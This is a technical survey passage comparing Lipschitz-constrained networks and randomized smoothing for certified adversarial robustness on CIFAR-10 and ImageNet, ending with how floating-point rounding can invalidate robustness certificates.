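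Hu and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results that show the same trade-off between networks. AOL and BRONet are earlier designs that impose the constraint in the layer. The radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
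| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy and, among networks trained without generated images, the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Enlarging LipNeXt without extra images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Every accuracy rose when generated images were added, consistent with the dependence on training-set size that Prach and Lampert found.

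The largest LipNeXt has about the same clean accuracy as the average adversarially trained network on RobustBench's ℓ2 track, 91.79%. Those networks average 76.36% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at radius 0.42. Part of that difference may be robustness that LipNeXt has but the margin formula can't prove, since the formula assumes that the margin falls at the fastest possible rate in every direction.

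ImageNet is much harder for Lipschitz networks. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. Training it for a radius of 1.0 instead lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, to 41.0%, with 22.4% certified accuracy. Even 57.0% is about 34 points below the clean accuracy of the best ordinary networks. LipNeXt beats the previous best Lipschitz network by 8 points at radius 1.0. The paper reports a 3-point lead at 36/255, but its table lists BRONet with generated images at 40.7%, half a point behind.

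### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing puts no constraint on the network. It takes any base classifier $f$ and defines a smoothed classifier $g$, whose prediction at $x$ is the class that $f$ most often gives to $x$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Suppose $f$ gives the top class with probability $p_A$ and no other class with probability above $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ keeps its prediction under every ℓ2 change smaller than

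$$R = \frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$.

The proof asks how badly a base classifier with these vote shares could behave when the adversary moves the input by $\delta$. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. With two classes, the top class loses the most votes if it occupies a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$, with the adversary pushing straight towards that boundary. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Dobriban and colleagues also used for their Gaussian classes. In that worst case, the share of the top class falls to

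$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

If the top class gets 90% of the votes with $\sigma = 0.5$, it keeps at least 75% after the input moves by 0.3, and at least 50% after a move of 0.64. The top class must therefore win for any move smaller than 0.64, whatever $f$ does elsewhere.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. A small perturbation therefore changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly.

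Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues point out that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's vote share, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, even if the base classifier changes abruptly. Applying the margin argument to two such functions gives Cohen and colleagues' radius exactly.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly. Cohen and colleagues therefore use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then draw 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class. From the count they compute a lower limit on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and they assign the remaining probability to a single rival. The radius is $\sigma$ times $\Phi^{-1}$ of the lower limit. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

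In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower limit of 0.897 and a radius of 0.63, slightly below the ideal 0.64. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius drops to about 0.55.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, so the radius is at most $3.8\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95.

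On 2019 hardware, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was correct on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%. The guarantee doesn't stop an adversary from forcing abstentions, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that a small sample can't identify the winner.

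### More noise, larger radius, lower clean accuracy

For fixed vote shares, the radius is proportional to $\sigma$, but increasing the noise changes the vote shares because it hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks on noisy images to limit this effect. The alternative is to remove the noise before classifying. The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, and the certificate remains valid even if the denoiser works badly.

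*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and their training covers a wide range of noise levels. The method finds the step whose noise level matches $\sigma$, rescales the noisy image for that step, and runs the model once to estimate the clean image. An existing classifier then labels the estimate, so neither network needs retraining.

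The table gives clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet for both methods.

| Base classifier | σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on noisy images | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on noisy images | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
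| Diffusion denoiser | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The sampling ceiling causes the zeros. In both methods, a larger $\sigma$ makes larger radii possible but lowers clean accuracy. The classifier that follows the denoiser has 88.6% accuracy without noise, so smoothing lowers accuracy by about 6 points at $\sigma = 0.25$ and almost 29 at $\sigma = 1.0$.

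Denoising gains 22 points at radius 0.5 but only about 1 point at radius 3, where the best earlier method in the paper's comparison reaches 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image, sometimes from another class. Running the usual sequence of random denoising steps makes this worse. The resulting images look sharper than the blurry single-step estimates, but the classifier recognises them less often.

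Some of the gain comes from extra data. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset and then fine-tuned on denoised images has 91.2% clean accuracy and 65.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With the same fine-tuning, a WideResNet and a diffusion model both trained only on CIFAR-10 reach 85.9% and 63.8%. The extra data therefore matter more for clean accuracy than for certified accuracy at this radius.

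Later work addresses the weaknesses separately. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's most damaging errors, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to replace the single $\sigma$ with noise levels that vary between inputs. This is not straightforward because the proof compares two noise distributions that must have the same $\sigma$.

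To reduce the computation needed for sampling, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise analytically through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports nearly tenfold faster certification. On CIFAR-10, for changes with an ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates) of 3, it reports a certified accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method listed. A network isn't exactly linear near an image, so these figures are comparable with sampled certificates only to the extent that the method bounds its approximation error.

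### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

An ℓ2 certificate of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions covers ℓ∞ changes only up to $R/\sqrt d$, because the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ are at ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ from its center. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers ℓ∞ changes up to $0.64/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0115$, or about 3/255.

These results make smoothing competitive at the smaller of the usual radii for certified training. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, so the smoothed transformer certifies at least 65.5% of images at 2/255. That is about as many as AD-CERT, the best interval-based method at that radius, and the transformer has 12 points more clean accuracy. The comparison favors smoothing, which uses larger networks and, for the transformer, more data. But even without outside data, the smoothed WideResNet has almost 7 points more clean accuracy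 than AD-CERT and about 1 point less certified accuracy.

Converting ℓ2 certificates into ℓ∞ guarantees does not work at 8/255, because covering that ball takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of CIFAR-10 images even at radius 1.5, far below the about 35% that interval-trained networks reach at 8/255. To certify 1.74 with a vote share of 0.9, the noise level $\sigma$ would have to be about 1.36, more than the whole range from black to white. On ImageNet, covering the customary 4/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

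Under Gaussian noise, the vote shares alone can't certify a prediction beyond ℓ2 radius $R$. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every perturbation longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same vote shares would change the smoothed prediction. For fixed $\sigma$ and vote shares, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. Going beyond this limit requires either more information about the base classifier or a different kind of noise.

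More pixels alone don't shrink the ℓ∞ radius, though, because larger images stay recognizable under more noise. Suppose an image has twice as many pixels along each side, and the base classifier first averages each two-by-two block. Averaging halves the noise, so $\sigma$ can double without changing the votes, and the ℓ2 radius doubles too. The number of dimensions quadruples, so $\sqrt d$ also doubles and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Smoothing under ℓ∞ is limited by how much noise per pixel an image can have, at a given level of detail, before its class becomes unrecognizable.

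Lipschitz networks can avoid the conversion by limiting how far the scores move under ℓ∞ changes. The adversary can then at most lower one score by $\varepsilon$ and raise another by $\varepsilon$, so the radius is half the margin. SortNet works this way and certifies more images at 8/255 than the interval-trained networks do.

### Certainty, speed and accuracy

Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The second point seems overstated. With $n$ samples and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the lower limit on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$ when all the votes agree, so going from one error in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on $\alpha$.

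The difference in speed is harder to overcome. A Lipschitz network certifies an image in one run. The diffusion method processes 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 graphics processor, so certifying one image using 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set at one noise level takes two weeks. For this reason, Prach and Lampert consider Lipschitz networks the most practical method with guarantees.

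Smoothing has higher certified accuracy, except perhaps at small radii on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.42. The smoothed transformer certifies 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5, and its clean accuracy is only 1.5 points lower than LipNeXt's. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 81.7%. The nearest figure for the transformer is 79.3% at radius 0.25, so its certified accuracy at 0.14 could be higher than LipNeXt's.

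On ImageNet, smoothing with a diffusion model certifies 54.3% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 22.4% for the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. Extra data and recent denoisers don't explain the whole gap, since a smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 certified 37% at the same radius, with 57% clean accuracy. The smoothing figures come from samples of 500 or 1,000 test images, so they are uncertain by a few points, but the gaps are much larger than that.

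### When rounding breaks the guarantee

The margin formula, like most verifiers' proofs, assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that a network run on a computer isn't a Lipschitz function. Rounding can move the outputs for two inputs apart by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are.

Rounding can make a Lipschitz certificate false, even though the certificate usually leaves some slack by underestimating the true radius. Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, using three small networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks ran in float32, a common format with about seven significant digits. For each network, a search found pairs of inputs that the network labelled differently although the certifier had guaranteed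 the same label. The radii in these cases were tiny, between $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A second search, restricted to test images, ordinary pixel values and the standard radii, found no false certificates.

The result changes if an adversary can tamper with the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But float32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.3 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125, and doing the same with 0.02 gives zero.

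The altered network kept 98.33% test accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those certified images, the search found an image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified images. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss false certificates.

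The certifier's calculations can also be wrong. Many programs estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early makes the estimated Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. If each of ten layers has a norm 1% above its estimate, the radius is about 10% too large. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in one widely used implementation that let a network appear certified on 98.42% of MNIST images at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on many of them.

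Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. An image gets a certificate only if, for every rival class $j$,

$$\text{lead over } j \;>\; L_j\,\varepsilon + D_j,$$

where $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of that lead and $D_j$ bounds the effect of rounding on it, both at the image itself and everywhere else in the ball. The method also checks that no intermediate number can grow too large for the format, and it computes spectral norms with a procedure that provably never underestimates them.

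This certifier rejected all the false certificates from the experiments and took milliseconds per image. The allowance reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding errors in a more precise format before deployment recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory also requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, which excludes the square roots in LipNeXt's final pooling step. LipNeXt's training uses bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits, so rounding could matter more for LipNeXt if the trained network also runs in that format.
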